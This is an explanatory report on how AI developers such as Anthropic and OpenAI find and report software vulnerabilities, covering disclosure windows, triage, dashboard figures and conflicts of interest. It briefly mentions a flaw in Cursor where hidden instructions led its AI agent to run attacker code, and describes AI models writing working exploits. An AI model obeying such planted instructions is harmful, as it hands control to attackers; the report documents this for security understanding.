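# AI Developers as Intermediaries in Software Vulnerability Disclosure

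## How software flaws are reported and fixed, and how AI developers entered the process

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a security flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publishing it only after a fix exists or a deadline has passed. A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that lets an attacker do something the software should prevent, such as reading another customer's files or taking over a server. The report is private at first because a description detailed enough to fix a flaw is usually detailed enough to exploit it. The flaw is published later because users need to know about problems in the software they run, and because vendors have often left flaws unfixed when they expected no publicity.

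Until recently, nearly all finders were people, such as independent researchers, academics and security company staff, who worked with automated tools. Since 2025, the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have used those models to find flaws in other people's software and have reported the results. These AI developers also make decisions that many separate parties used to make: how long a maintainer has before a flaw is published, who gets early warning, and who may use the strongest flaw-finding models. Nobody appointed them to this role, and they wrote most of the rules they follow.

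### One flaw, from discovery to installation

In early 2026, Anthropic researchers using the company's Claude Mythos Preview model reported a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a free operating system. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced the fix through the project's public records.

The flaw was in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. TCP lets a receiver confirm which stretches of data arrived, so that the sender repeats only the missing ones. OpenBSD failed to reject a confirmation for a stretch that began before the oldest data still awaiting confirmation. Anyone could crash an OpenBSD server by sending it a couple of malformed packets.

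Anthropic found the flaw, which was a zero-day, meaning that the people responsible for the software did not yet know of it. The finder of a zero-day can publish it immediately, sell the knowledge, tell no one, or write an exploit, which is code or a method that makes use of the flaw. Anthropic reported it privately to OpenBSD's maintainers. Maintainers of open-source projects, who are often unpaid, look after the code and release fixes. For commercial software, the report would have gone to the vendor, the company that makes the product and is responsible for fixing it.

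A usable report names the affected version, explains the mistake and includes a proof of concept, which is a small input or program that triggers the flaw on demand. Under Anthropic's standing policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a report also includes a suggested patch if the tools have produced one, and a label if AI found the flaw. Some reports get no reply, in which case the finder can turn to a coordinator, a third party that finds the right contact, passes the report on and helps settle the timing of disclosure.

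The maintainer first triages the report, checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether it is already known. Duplicate reports arise through rediscovery, when different people find the same flaw independently. Severity is partly a matter of judgement. Assessors usually grade flaws from low to critical, often with the help of CVSS, a formula that gives a score from 0 to 10. For example, Anthropic's public dashboard of its findings (2026) lists a score of 9.8 for a flaw in the chat software Rocket.Chat that lets an outsider skip the login and act as administrator. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a finding can have separate severity ratings from Claude, the outside security firm that reviewed it and the maintainer. If Anthropic and the maintainer disagree, Anthropic's policy is generally to defer to the maintainer. The maintainer may also decide not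 to fix a real flaw, for instance because attackers cannot normally reach the affected code.

OpenBSD's maintainers fixed the flaw by adding one check, which makes the kernel (the core of the operating system) ignore any confirmation that begins too early. They published the patch on 25 March 2026 as item 025 in the corrections for version 7.8 and labelled it a reliability fix.

The disclosure window is the time between the private report of a flaw and its planned publication, by custom 90 days. If several organisations must prepare together, they may agree on an embargo and keep the flaw secret until a set time. An open-source patch is public, and a skilled reader can work backwards from the changed lines to the mistake, so finders often hold back the technical details for a while after a fix. Anthropic spoke publicly about the OpenBSD flaw on 7 April, thirteen days after the patch. Anthropic's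 *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's own wait from 45 days to 30, as part of a policy that takes effect in January 2027.

Item 025 is OpenBSD's own numbering, which does not help a hospital work out which of its machines are exposed. The hospital can use the CVE record, an entry with a unique number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Security teams, scanning tools and government warnings can all use that number to refer to the same flaw. For example, CVE-2026-5194 refers to a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library. The middle figure is a year and the last is a serial number. Mythos Preview built an exploit for this flaw that, as Anthropic described it in May 2026, would let an attacker forge certificates and host a fake bank website that looked perfectly genuine.

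CVE records and advisories are a poor way to count flaws, though. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's findings had resulted in 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub Security Advisories, a separate type of notice published on the code-hosting site GitHub. A single finding may have both. One FreeBSD flaw on the dashboard has two CVE numbers, and some maintainers release fixes without publishing a notice.

The last step is for users to install the patch. A library such as wolfSSL requires more steps because it is built into other products. Each manufacturer must add the corrected version to its own product and ship an update before device owners can install anything. For this reason, Anthropic cautions that its count of patched flaws does not mean the patches have spread widely. An attacker who reads the published record can still use the flaw against any machine that still runs the vulnerable version.

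### The older intermediaries

Intermediaries have helped finders and vendors since the late 1980s. They stand between those who find flaws and those who must fix or defend against them. The oldest is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which the US defence research agency DARPA set up in 1988 after the Morris worm disabled thousands of machines on the early internet. CERT/CC still accepts reports that finders cannot get to a vendor themselves, contacts the affected vendors and publishes advisories.

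Bug bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd run reward schemes for vendors. They receive reports from outside researchers, screen them and handle payment.

Commercial buyers also pay finders, for different purposes. The Zero Day Initiative, which belongs to the security company Trend Micro, buys flaws, reports them to the vendor and protects its own customers until the vendor fixes them. Dealers such as Zerodium bought exploits to resell to governments, a trade that depends on the vendor not knowing about the flaws.

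Project Zero, a team that Google founded in 2014, searches other companies' products for flaws at Google's expense and gives the vendor 90 days before it publishes them. Much of the industry came to treat 90 days as the norm. The team is the nearest precedent for what AI developers now do, since a large technology company chose the targets and set the terms. But it was a small group of specialists, and it reported no more flaws than vendors could handle.

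The CVE programme keeps the catalogue. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has run it since 1999 with US government funding. MITRE authorises several hundred other bodies to issue CVE numbers, each within its own field. These CVE Numbering Authorities include vendors, open-source projects, national agencies, coordinators and bounty platforms. The body that issues a number also writes the record, so vendors often write the public descriptions of their own flaws.

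### Finding became cheap, fixing did not

All of these arrangements were based on the assumption that serious flaws were hard to find. There were few specialists, and one might spend weeks finding a single flaw.

The best-documented measure of how far that has changed is CyberGym, a benchmark (a standard test) built from 1,507 real flaws in 188 software projects. Its main task gives a model a program's source code and a short description of a flaw, and the model must write a proof of concept that triggers the flaw. *CyberGym* (2025), first released in June 2025, reported that the best combination tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet running in the OpenHands agent framework, succeeded on 11.9% of the flaws. The paper's conference version put the best result at about 20%. By April 2026, TechSpot reported, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%. Anthropic's *Launching an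 opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published in October, described a rise from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85%.

Anthropic describes those percentages as vulnerabilities found, which overstates the result. A model that starts from a description of the flaw is reproducing a known mistake, while an auditor facing a million lines of unfamiliar code has no such hint. *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026), in which the security company depthfirst launched a rival benchmark, makes the same objection. It says that CyberGym's main task measures neither the discovery of unknown flaws nor the number of false alarms a model raises, and that frontier models had little room left to improve on it by August 2026.

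A good deal of evidence shows that models also find unknown flaws, an ability the benchmark cannot measure. By early November, the external firms that Anthropic pays to check its findings had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Maintainers had already noticed a change in AI-written reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel, quoted by Willison, recalled months of obviously wrong reports and then a sudden turn: "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched." Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, was by then spending hours a day on reports, many of them very good.

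Exploits also became easier to write. Anthropic had its models try to exploit already-patched flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181.

The later steps have not sped up to match. In October 2026, Anthropic counted over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November, there were 37,966 candidates and 6,376 had been reviewed, so the models had added almost 9,000 candidates while people had reviewed a few hundred more.

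Later in the process, repairs lag behind reports. Alan Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, recorded the first published figures, which showed 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects and 97 patched as of 22 May. By 2 November, 5,087 had been reported to 680 projects and 629 patched. Maintainers were fixing more than before, but the number of reports without a known patch had roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The latter figure somewhat overstates the danger, because 3,225 of the reports were sent without being checked by an outside firm and may include false alarms, and some of the rest were only days old.

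Anthropic has drawn two different conclusions from this experience. In May it said the bottleneck was the human capacity to triage and report flaws and to design and deploy patches. In November, when it shortened its deadlines, it argued that the old norms were wrongly based on fixes moving at human speed, because models can now help write them. Both statements can be true of different steps, since a model may draft a patch in minutes, but a maintainer must still decide whether it breaks something else, release it, and wait for users to install it. The dashboard's figures fit the May statement better.

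SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026) reports that OpenAI, too, now sees patching as the bottleneck. The company said in June that its models find flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Both companies sell the tools they recommend as part of the remedy. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank without that stake in the models' sales, reached a similar conclusion. Its *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) describes AI developers as surfacing flaws in open-source code faster than anyone can triage them, and calls on those developers to do more about it.

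### How AI developers entered the process

OpenAI had written rules for disclosing vulnerabilities before the surge in reports. In 2025 it said that its systems had found zero-days in other people's software and that it expected many more. Most of the institutions and rules now in dispute date from an eight-month period in 2026.

- 9 June 2025: In OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company announced its policy for reporting flaws in other organisations' software, with deadlines open-ended by default.
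- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work while the public had none.
- 22 May 2026: Anthropic drew attention to its new public dashboard of reported flaws in an update on Glasswing.
- 22 June 2026: With the security firm Trail of Bits, OpenAI launched the programme it describes in *Patch the Planet* (2026), which offers open-source maintainers AI-assisted searches, human review and help with patches.
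- 14 July 2026: The US government announced Gold Eagle, which Inside Privacy, a legal blog, describes as a federal clearinghouse for sharing information about AI-found flaws.
- August 2026: The US cybersecurity agency CISA launched Gold Eagle's software for screening incoming reports, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.
- 21 October 2026: OpenAI gave its account of a two-month joint effort to repair critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites.
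- 16 November 2026: Anthropic cut its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others, for reports it sends from 1 January 2027.

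## How an AI developer's role differs from a software vendor's

The 30-day window that Anthropic announced in November 2026 applies to software that Anthropic does not make. A vendor that gives itself 30 days to repair a flaw is planning its own work, but under Anthropic's window the work falls to the software's maintainer, and users are at risk if the maintainer runs late.

A software vendor receives reports from outsiders about flaws in its own product, and it has the source code, test systems and update channel it needs to fix them. It also answers to customers, who have usually paid it under a contract and can complain, cancel or occasionally sue. These pressures are often weak, since most software licences disclaim liability and few customers can judge how secure a product is. But they give the vendor some reason to consider the people harmed when it delays a fix.

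An AI developer sends vulnerability reports, whereas a software vendor receives them. The developer can draft a patch, but usually only the maintainer or vendor can release one to users. The developer has no contract with the volunteer who spends an evening checking its report, or with a hospital that attackers break into because the details became public before the hospital had updated. For open-source software, the maintainer usually has no contract with the hospital either. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws in other organisations' software, states that it "does not create a contract" and that nobody should rely on it.

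### The same companies as vendors

OpenAI and Anthropic also make software. Their chatbots, coding tools and servers can have ordinary flaws, such as a faulty permission check that exposes another customer's data. Each company has separate rules for people who report these flaws.

Anthropic controls the timing of disclosure in both roles. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, requires finders to keep a flaw in the company's systems secret, including its existence, until Anthropic gives written notice. Its May 2026 bug bounty rules contain the same condition. The company promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and to act promptly, but neither document sets a deadline for fixing the flaw or allowing publication. Anthropic also promises not to take legal action against finders who follow the rules, so someone who publishes early may lose that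 protection.

A maintainer who receives a report from Anthropic has much less control. Under the rules for 2027, a maintainer making progress on a fix can ask for 14 more days. If a maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and publish when the original window closes.

The two roles also come with different standards of proof. People who report flaws to Anthropic must validate each one and supply a working proof of concept, and Anthropic may close AI-written false positives as "Not Applicable". Yet Anthropic has sent open-source maintainers thousands of reports that no outside firm had checked. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, according to Anthropic's dashboard, but the others had to do checking that Anthropic, as a vendor, expects finders to do.

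OpenAI's rules for outside finders and its rules for itself are more alike. In its policy on CVE numbers for its own products, OpenAI (2025) asks finders to stay silent until it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation, and then agrees a timeline with them. When OpenAI finds a vulnerability in another vendor's software, it usually waits for the vendor's consent to publish and sets no deadline. However, it lists exceptions, such as when the vendor is unresponsive or has not acted diligently. It may also inform CISA or similar bodies abroad without the vendor's consent. Its CVE policy lists no similar exceptions for outside finders.

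OpenAI raised its top reward for critical flaws in its own products from $20,000 to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. But when it finds flaws in other companies' products, it generally stays out of their bounty schemes, so the vendors don't have to pay it a reward and it isn't bound by the secrecy terms that such schemes often impose.

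Some of these differences are defensible. When OpenAI or Anthropic repairs its own servers, every user is protected at once, and publishing the flaw earlier would help attackers while giving users little to do. Users of an open-source library have to install the fix themselves, so they need to know about it. Publication therefore matters less after a server repair, but this does not explain why a finder should have no deadline for pressing the company to make the repair.

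An AI developer and a software vendor can both issue CVE numbers, but only for software they supply. Callahan's *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* reports that Anthropic gained this authority on 28 July 2026 for software that it develops, maintains or distributes. The authority does not cover flaws that Claude finds in other people's projects.

### How AI companies receive reports

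Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* that many AI companies have no published rules for reporting vulnerabilities. Because many companies that call themselves AI companies use little AI, they took product lists in nine AI-related categories from Gartner, a market research firm. After merging duplicates, they had 264 vendors. They looked for a way to report flaws to each one, using bug bounty platforms, web searches, company sites and security.txt files, in which websites list their security contacts.

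The study found no reporting channel at 96 of the vendors, or 36%. In 168 policy documents collected from the rest, only 48 vendors, or 18% of the full sample, explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

The companies that supply AI models did much better than those averages. Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of vendors of data science and machine-learning platforms, and 48% of model providers mentioned AI vulnerabilities. So the 36% figure mostly describes other parts of the AI industry. The researchers may have missed some contact addresses, but they expected that an outside finder would have missed them too. A company may also fix AI flaws without mentioning AI in its policy, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor did with a flaw that let hidden instructions make the tool's AI agent run an attacker's code.

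The policies that mentioned AI most often accepted reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security failures. All nine that addressed unauthorised access to data accepted reports about it, but only three of eleven accepted jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules. OpenAI's reason, quoted by Piao and colleagues, is that problems with a model's behaviour are not standalone flaws that can be fixed directly. OpenAI and Anthropic both take reports of jailbreaks through separate channels, and OpenAI has a second bounty scheme for some kinds of AI misuse. But both companies handle the weaknesses most specific to their own products largely outside the system of private reports, fixes and CVE numbers that they use for flaws in other organisations' software.

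*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre, Appel and 32 others, proposes a central body that would take some of this control away from AI companies. The body would receive reports about AI systems, pass them to every affected company, and set the disclosure period for sensitive flaws. An AI developer would then have to work to someone else's deadline, as open-source maintainers already do.

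### Broker, clearinghouse and gatekeeper

A central body of that kind would be both a broker and a clearinghouse. A broker controls where a report goes and negotiates its publication date, as CERT/CC does when a finder cannot reach a vendor.

A clearinghouse collects findings from many sources and decides which are duplicates, which are most urgent and who receives them. While it waits for fixes, it also holds information about flaws that would be valuable to an attacker.

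A gatekeeper decides who may use a flaw-finding tool or learn about a flaw early. Anthropic became one in April 2026 when it limited Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations. That figure comes from *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security.

AI developers combine these jobs in different ways. Five questions show who has the power in any particular programme:

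- Who chooses the targets?
- Who holds the findings before they are public?
- Who sets the clock?
- Who grants access to the tool and to early knowledge?
- Who can refuse?

A company that sets disclosure deadlines has a broker's power, and usually more, because a broker has to negotiate. It also has the power of a clearinghouse if it holds findings about many projects, and of a gatekeeper if it decides who gets access. Whether the people who must make the repairs agreed to take part can be judged by how the targets were chosen and whether maintainers could refuse.

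| Question | Anthropic's reports to open-source projects | OpenAI's Patch the Planet |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the targets? | Anthropic, unless a maintainer asks for a search | Maintainers apply, the organisers select, and both agree where to look |
| Who holds the findings? | Anthropic and six outside security firms, then the maintainer | Trail of Bits and other partners, then the maintainer |
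| Who sets the clock? | Anthropic | The maintainer |
| Who grants access? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who can refuse? | Maintainers can decline to fix a flaw, but cannot veto the search or publication | Maintainers can decline to take part and can reject patches |

Anthropic's policy covers closed-source software only where Anthropic has authorisation for the research, so a commercial vendor can keep Anthropic out of its proprietary code. Volunteer open-source maintainers cannot refuse in the same way, because open-source licences let anyone study the code. Anthropic, however, tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports.

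Anthropic also holds a large stock of findings. By 2 November 2026, only 1,862 of the flaws its outside firms had confirmed, fewer than a third, had been reported to maintainers after confirmation. Some of the rest were already known, and Anthropic says it has not yet reported many others because its capacity is limited.

Patch the Planet gives maintainers more control but reaches fewer of them. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* lists 72 codebases, while Anthropic has sent reports to 680 projects. Maintainers had accepted patches for 472 of Patch the Planet's 2,055 issues, or 23%, and had patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported. This comparison favours Patch the Planet, because its maintainers wanted the help and its engineers write patches themselves. The two programmes may also count different kinds of problem.

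The answers can differ between programmes at the same company. OpenAI's researchers also search software whose makers have not applied for help. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that they had found five exploitable flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and more than ten in Apple's Safari. OpenAI's general policy for such findings allows it to publish without the vendor's consent in specified circumstances.

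In an article for the think tank CEPA, Elly Rostoum argues that Anthropic is "behaving like a regulator" because it sets the terms of disclosure, access and deployment. The comparison works for deadlines and access but less well for repairs, since Anthropic cannot order anyone to make them. A regulator also gets its powers from a law, and courts can overturn its decisions. Rostoum argues that AI developers are filling a gap because governments have not yet built that kind of oversight.

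### Comparison with the older intermediaries

Project Zero, the closest precedent, reported 376 flaws under its 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021, by its own count. Anthropic has reported 5,087 flaws from about one year of searching. Bounty platforms also handle large volumes, but for vendors that signed up to receive reports. CERT/CC mostly works on flaws that others report to it.

The larger difference is that an AI developer controls the tool that finds the vulnerabilities. Project Zero relied on skilled people and testing software. It published much of the software, and a rich vendor could hire similar people. CERT/CC and HackerOne do not control how finders work. Anthropic and OpenAI decide who can use their strongest models, and can withhold a model from the maintainer who has to check its findings.

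Any one company's lead may be short. In June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, slightly higher than Mythos Preview. But OpenAI also restricted access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, so competition gave defenders a second company to apply to rather than open access.

The sources of income differ too. The US government funds much of CERT/CC's work. Google funds Project Zero, and Google's income does not depend on how many flaws the team finds. Vendors pay the bounty platforms, which therefore have a reason to keep vendors happy. AI developers earn money from the models that find flaws and, increasingly, from products that help fix them.

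AI developers also compete with the independent finders whom the older intermediaries served. OpenAI found a Firefox flaw that Mozilla patched two days before the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. According to OpenAI, five of the six teams that had signed up to attack Firefox withdrew because of the patch. The patch made Firefox users safer, but the teams that withdrew lost their chance at a prize.

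### Conflicts of interest

An AI developer's search for flaws also promotes the model it sells. Anthropic gave members of Project Glasswing $100 million worth of credits for its own model, Mythos Preview, and donated $4 million to open-source organisations, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Members that build their security work around the model while it is free are likely to pay for it once the credits run out. OpenAI similarly gives maintainers in Patch the Planet six months of ChatGPT Pro.

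Both companies also sell defensive products. Anthropic named cybersecurity as a near-term business opportunity in a filing with the US financial regulator on 26 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Firms Build Cybersecurity Businesses as Model Risks Grow*. Its Claude Security product looks for flaws in customers' code and helps repair them. OpenAI offers a similar tool, Codex Security, and lets approved security companies build its models into their products. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, reportedly expects cybersecurity to become a "huge business" for the company within two years.

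These products give AI developers a financial interest in the rules they write. A short disclosure window makes AI-written patches more valuable, because a vendor that cannot write a patch by hand in time has a reason to buy help. Anthropic's argument that models can now help write fixes may be correct, but it also gives vendors a reason to buy Anthropic's products.

Finding vulnerabilities also brings an AI developer publicity. Schneier's blog describes "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes" around the launch of Glasswing. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic, then valued at about $380 billion, was reportedly preparing to go public, and suggested that withholding the model could benefit the company in the long run. A company that wants attention has a reason to emphasise how many flaws it finds and how dramatic they are, rather than the slower work of fixing them. Anthropic's dashboard is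 some evidence that the company is not doing this, since it shows how few of the reported flaws have been patched.

Some of the affected companies are partners or rivals of the AI developer. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the Glasswing members, along with the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Google competes with Anthropic in AI models and supplies it with computing power. Early access lets members repair their products before competitors outside the programme can run the same search.

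Commercial agreements have also affected who could learn about flaws. Until May 2026, Glasswing members had to keep their findings inside the programme, according to Quartz (2026). Tech Brew reports that Anthropic said the partners had originally asked for the confidentiality agreements. The revised terms let members share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public if they follow responsible-disclosure standards.

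OpenAI's work on Chrome and Safari raises the opposite concern, because Google and Apple compete with it. The reports help those companies' users, and OpenAI withheld exploit details. Still, it named its competitors' products in an announcement that promoted its own. None of this proves that either AI developer has spared a partner or treated a rival harshly, but it would be hard to tell without an outside audit. Anthropic's public ledger covers only open-source software, and it omits each project's name until the disclosure window closes.

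An AI developer can also start protecting its own systems from a flaw before other users know the flaw exists. When OpenAI finds a flaw in someone else's software, a member of its disclosure team checks whether OpenAI uses the affected code and, if it does, alerts the relevant teams. Any company would want to do this, and the Zero Day Initiative similarly protects its own customers before a fix is public.

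AI developers can reply that their interests mostly match the public's. They need maintainers to take their next report seriously, and a leak of unfixed flaws would badly damage a company that sells security products. Good work seems to earn trust. One maintainer in Patch the Planet said its reports were better than any others their own project had received that year, although Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish.

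AI developers also depend on much of the software they search. OpenAI says some of its findings come from audits of open-source code it uses itself. A flaw in the Linux kernel, for example, could expose an AI developer's models and its customers' data. Anthropic gives a broader reason for Glasswing. It says similar capabilities will soon spread to people who may not use them safely. If so, everyone has an interest in repairing important software before that happens.

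This reply is most convincing for widely used software, where AI developers share the danger and many people would notice careless reports, and less so for specialised programs that AI developers do not run. Anthropic has reported flaws in some of those too, including one in DHIS2, a system that health ministries use to manage patient and public health data, so its work extends beyond its own needs. But a shared interest in getting a flaw fixed does not determine who should be told first or how long the others should wait. Once an AI developer has protected its own systems, its dependence on the software gives it much less reason to care how long everyone else remains at risk.

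## Checking AI-found flaws before reporting them

When an AI model finds a possible flaw in code, someone has to check it before a maintainer can safely act on it. The AI developer can check it, pay an outside firm to do so, or leave it to the maintainer. Checking takes a lot of time. On 5 November 2026, Anthropic emailed 45 vulnerability reports to the maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl. The reports came from OSS Scanner, a service that sends unreviewed findings to open-source projects that ask for them. The maintainers needed several days of hard work to reach a first verdict on all 45, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

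### The steps of triage

A more serious curl flaw, which Anthropic had reported on 15 September, shows what the checking involves. The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released. curl can use a protocol called HTTP/2 to run several transfers over one connection. If a malicious server cut off an upload in a certain way, curl released a piece of memory but kept its address. Data from the server could then fill that memory, and curl could run some of that data as code.

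Triage starts with reproducing the fault, which means making the software fail on demand. Anthropic sent curl a packaged test environment in which anyone could trigger the flaw, and the maintainers confirmed it within hours. Models now do much of this work. Stenberg recalls that writing a reproducer used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work, but "now it's just a prompt or two". Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, which works on a widely used encryption library, said an engineer can verify a flaw right away if the report comes with a real exploit (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). Under Anthropic's standard process, an outside security firm still repeats the test before the report goes out.

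A crash in a test may be harmless if no attacker can supply the input that causes it. The checker therefore has to work out who controls the input and which attacks the project aims to withstand (its threat model). To exploit the curl flaw, an attacker needed a victim who was uploading about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server. The attacker also had to know the victim's type of processor and how curl would arrange its memory.

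Models are less reliable at this step because the answer depends on what the maintainers intend as well as on the code. PyCA, which maintains cryptography libraries for Python, had documented its security assumptions. *Introducing Patch the Planet*, Trail of Bits' account of the first week of OpenAI's programme for maintainers, reports that this documentation sharply reduced false positives. An AI model can apply a threat model, but someone who knows the project usually has to write it down first.

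The checker also looks for duplicates. Trail of Bits considers this the easiest part to automate, since even simple AI tools do well at comparing a new report with a project's open issues, especially if they match the affected lines of code. But an outsider cannot see reports that the project is keeping private. AI developers also duplicate their own findings. In November, Anthropic lowered three totals on its dashboard, mainly because many of the findings it had reported were duplicates. Some maintainers had probably spent time on the same flaw twice.

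People still have to correct the severity rating. According to Trail of Bits, models without guidance rate everything as critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, has the best figures. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had by then assessed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They found 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were high or critical, so the model had overrated nearly a third of the real flaws. The curl maintainers rated the HTTP/2 flaw high rather than critical because an attack needed so many conditions that it would most likely just crash the program.

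Models can also write the report, though maintainers complain about the length. Stenberg says that AI-written reports to curl now run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves. In a guide for people who report flaws, he asks for a first paragraph written by a human that explains the problem and the harm in a few sentences. He argues that anyone who cannot write that paragraph does not yet understand the flaw well enough to report it. He also asks reporters to identify the earliest version affected and stay available for questions.

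The last step is to draft a patch. A few of the patches that came with the 45 curl reports were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to analyse the problem and write the fix. One report had the problem backwards, and accepting its patch without reading it would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg still encourages reporters to send imperfect patches, because one that is 80% right saves the maintainers work.

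### What Anthropic's 94.2% measures

Anthropic's dashboard gives these figures for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before any check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that one of six outside firms examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed findings that a firm judged to be real, or 94.2% |
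| Reported after review | 1,862 | Confirmed findings that went to maintainers |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Findings that went to maintainers without the same independent check |

Anthropic calls the 94.2% its true positive rate. A finding counts as a true positive if the firm decides the bug is real, even if someone else had already reported it. The rate also includes "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to repair.

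Anthropic uses this broad definition because the firms can test whether a bug exists, but Anthropic learns whether a maintainer plans to fix it only after the maintainer has read the report. Anthropic also warns that the firms may sometimes misjudge a finding, and it considers the number of patches a slower but more reliable measure of impact.

A trial of OSS Scanner shows how much the definition of a true positive can matter. Penetration testers, who specialize in breaking into systems, assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of the scanner, covering 48 projects. Pogorelec reports that one finding was invalid and that 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings. The other 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure. The true positive rate would be 99% under the dashboard's definition, which counts duplicates, but only 88% of the findings were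 both real and new.

The 94.2% may not hold for the 31,590 candidates that no firm has reviewed. If it did, almost 30,000 of them would be real flaws, but the reviewed findings were not a random sample. Anthropic and its firms give priority to flaws that look critical or high, so the remaining candidates probably include a larger share of minor ones, and models have trouble telling a minor vulnerability from an ordinary bug. The model rated 44 of curl's 45 reports as low severity, and the maintainers accepted only five as vulnerabilities. The unreviewed candidates may also contain more unnoticed duplicates.

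Anthropic made a narrower projection in May. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 candidates as high or critical, and reviewers had agreed with that rating for 62.4% of the ones they checked. Applying that rate to all 6,202, Anthropic projected that the model had found nearly 3,900 flaws of that severity. This is more reasonable than applying 94.2% to every candidate, because it compares candidates that the model rated alike. It still assumes that the reviewers did not start with the most promising ones. Anthropic could largely settle the question by having its firms check a random sample of 400 candidates, which would be enough to estimate the true rate to within about five percentage points.

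### Confirmed flaws that maintainers may not know about

The firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had reported after review. Some of these flaws were already known, so Anthropic was not keeping all 4,147 secret, but known bugs probably explain only a small part of the gap. In the OSS Scanner trial, about one genuine finding in nine was a duplicate. The same share of the 6,009 would be about 690.

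Direct reports could explain more of the gap. The two counts of reported findings add up to exactly 5,087, Anthropic's total, so the total does not count any report twice. But a firm may confirm a finding after Anthropic has already sent it directly. OSS Scanner's rules allow this, and the dashboard's definitions do not make clear how such a finding is counted. If it counts as both confirmed and directly reported, it would seem to be part of the gap even though the maintainer already knows about it. At the extreme, if firms later confirmed all 3,225 direct reports, only 922 confirmed findings would remain unreported, including any that were already known.

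Anthropic also publishes a ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report. It had 7,349 entries on 2 November, 2,262 more than the number of reported findings. Some of those entries are for findings that Anthropic has withdrawn or marked as duplicates, so if the ledger is complete, somewhat fewer than 2,262 findings were waiting to be reported.

The exact number of real flaws Anthropic holds is uncertain, but in May it counted 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity that it still intended to disclose. More reviewers alone would not have cleared this backlog, because the flaws had already passed review. Several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

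### Who should do the checking

OpenAI and Trail of Bits have people check every finding in Patch the Planet before it reaches a maintainer. Trail of Bits freed dozens of its engineers from other work for the first week, and they worked on 19 projects. They opened 64 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), and maintainers had merged 37 when Trail of Bits published its account. The engineers also added tests and security checks that will stay useful after the reported bugs are fixed.

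This approach leaves maintainers with the least work, since they can spend their time on repairs rather than false alarms. Within hours, the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic, wrote and merged fixes for all eight issues that Trail of Bits had reported privately. The drawback is the amount of skilled labour required. Dozens of engineers worked on 19 projects, and there are too few such people to do the same for the more than 1,000 open-source projects that Anthropic had scanned by May.

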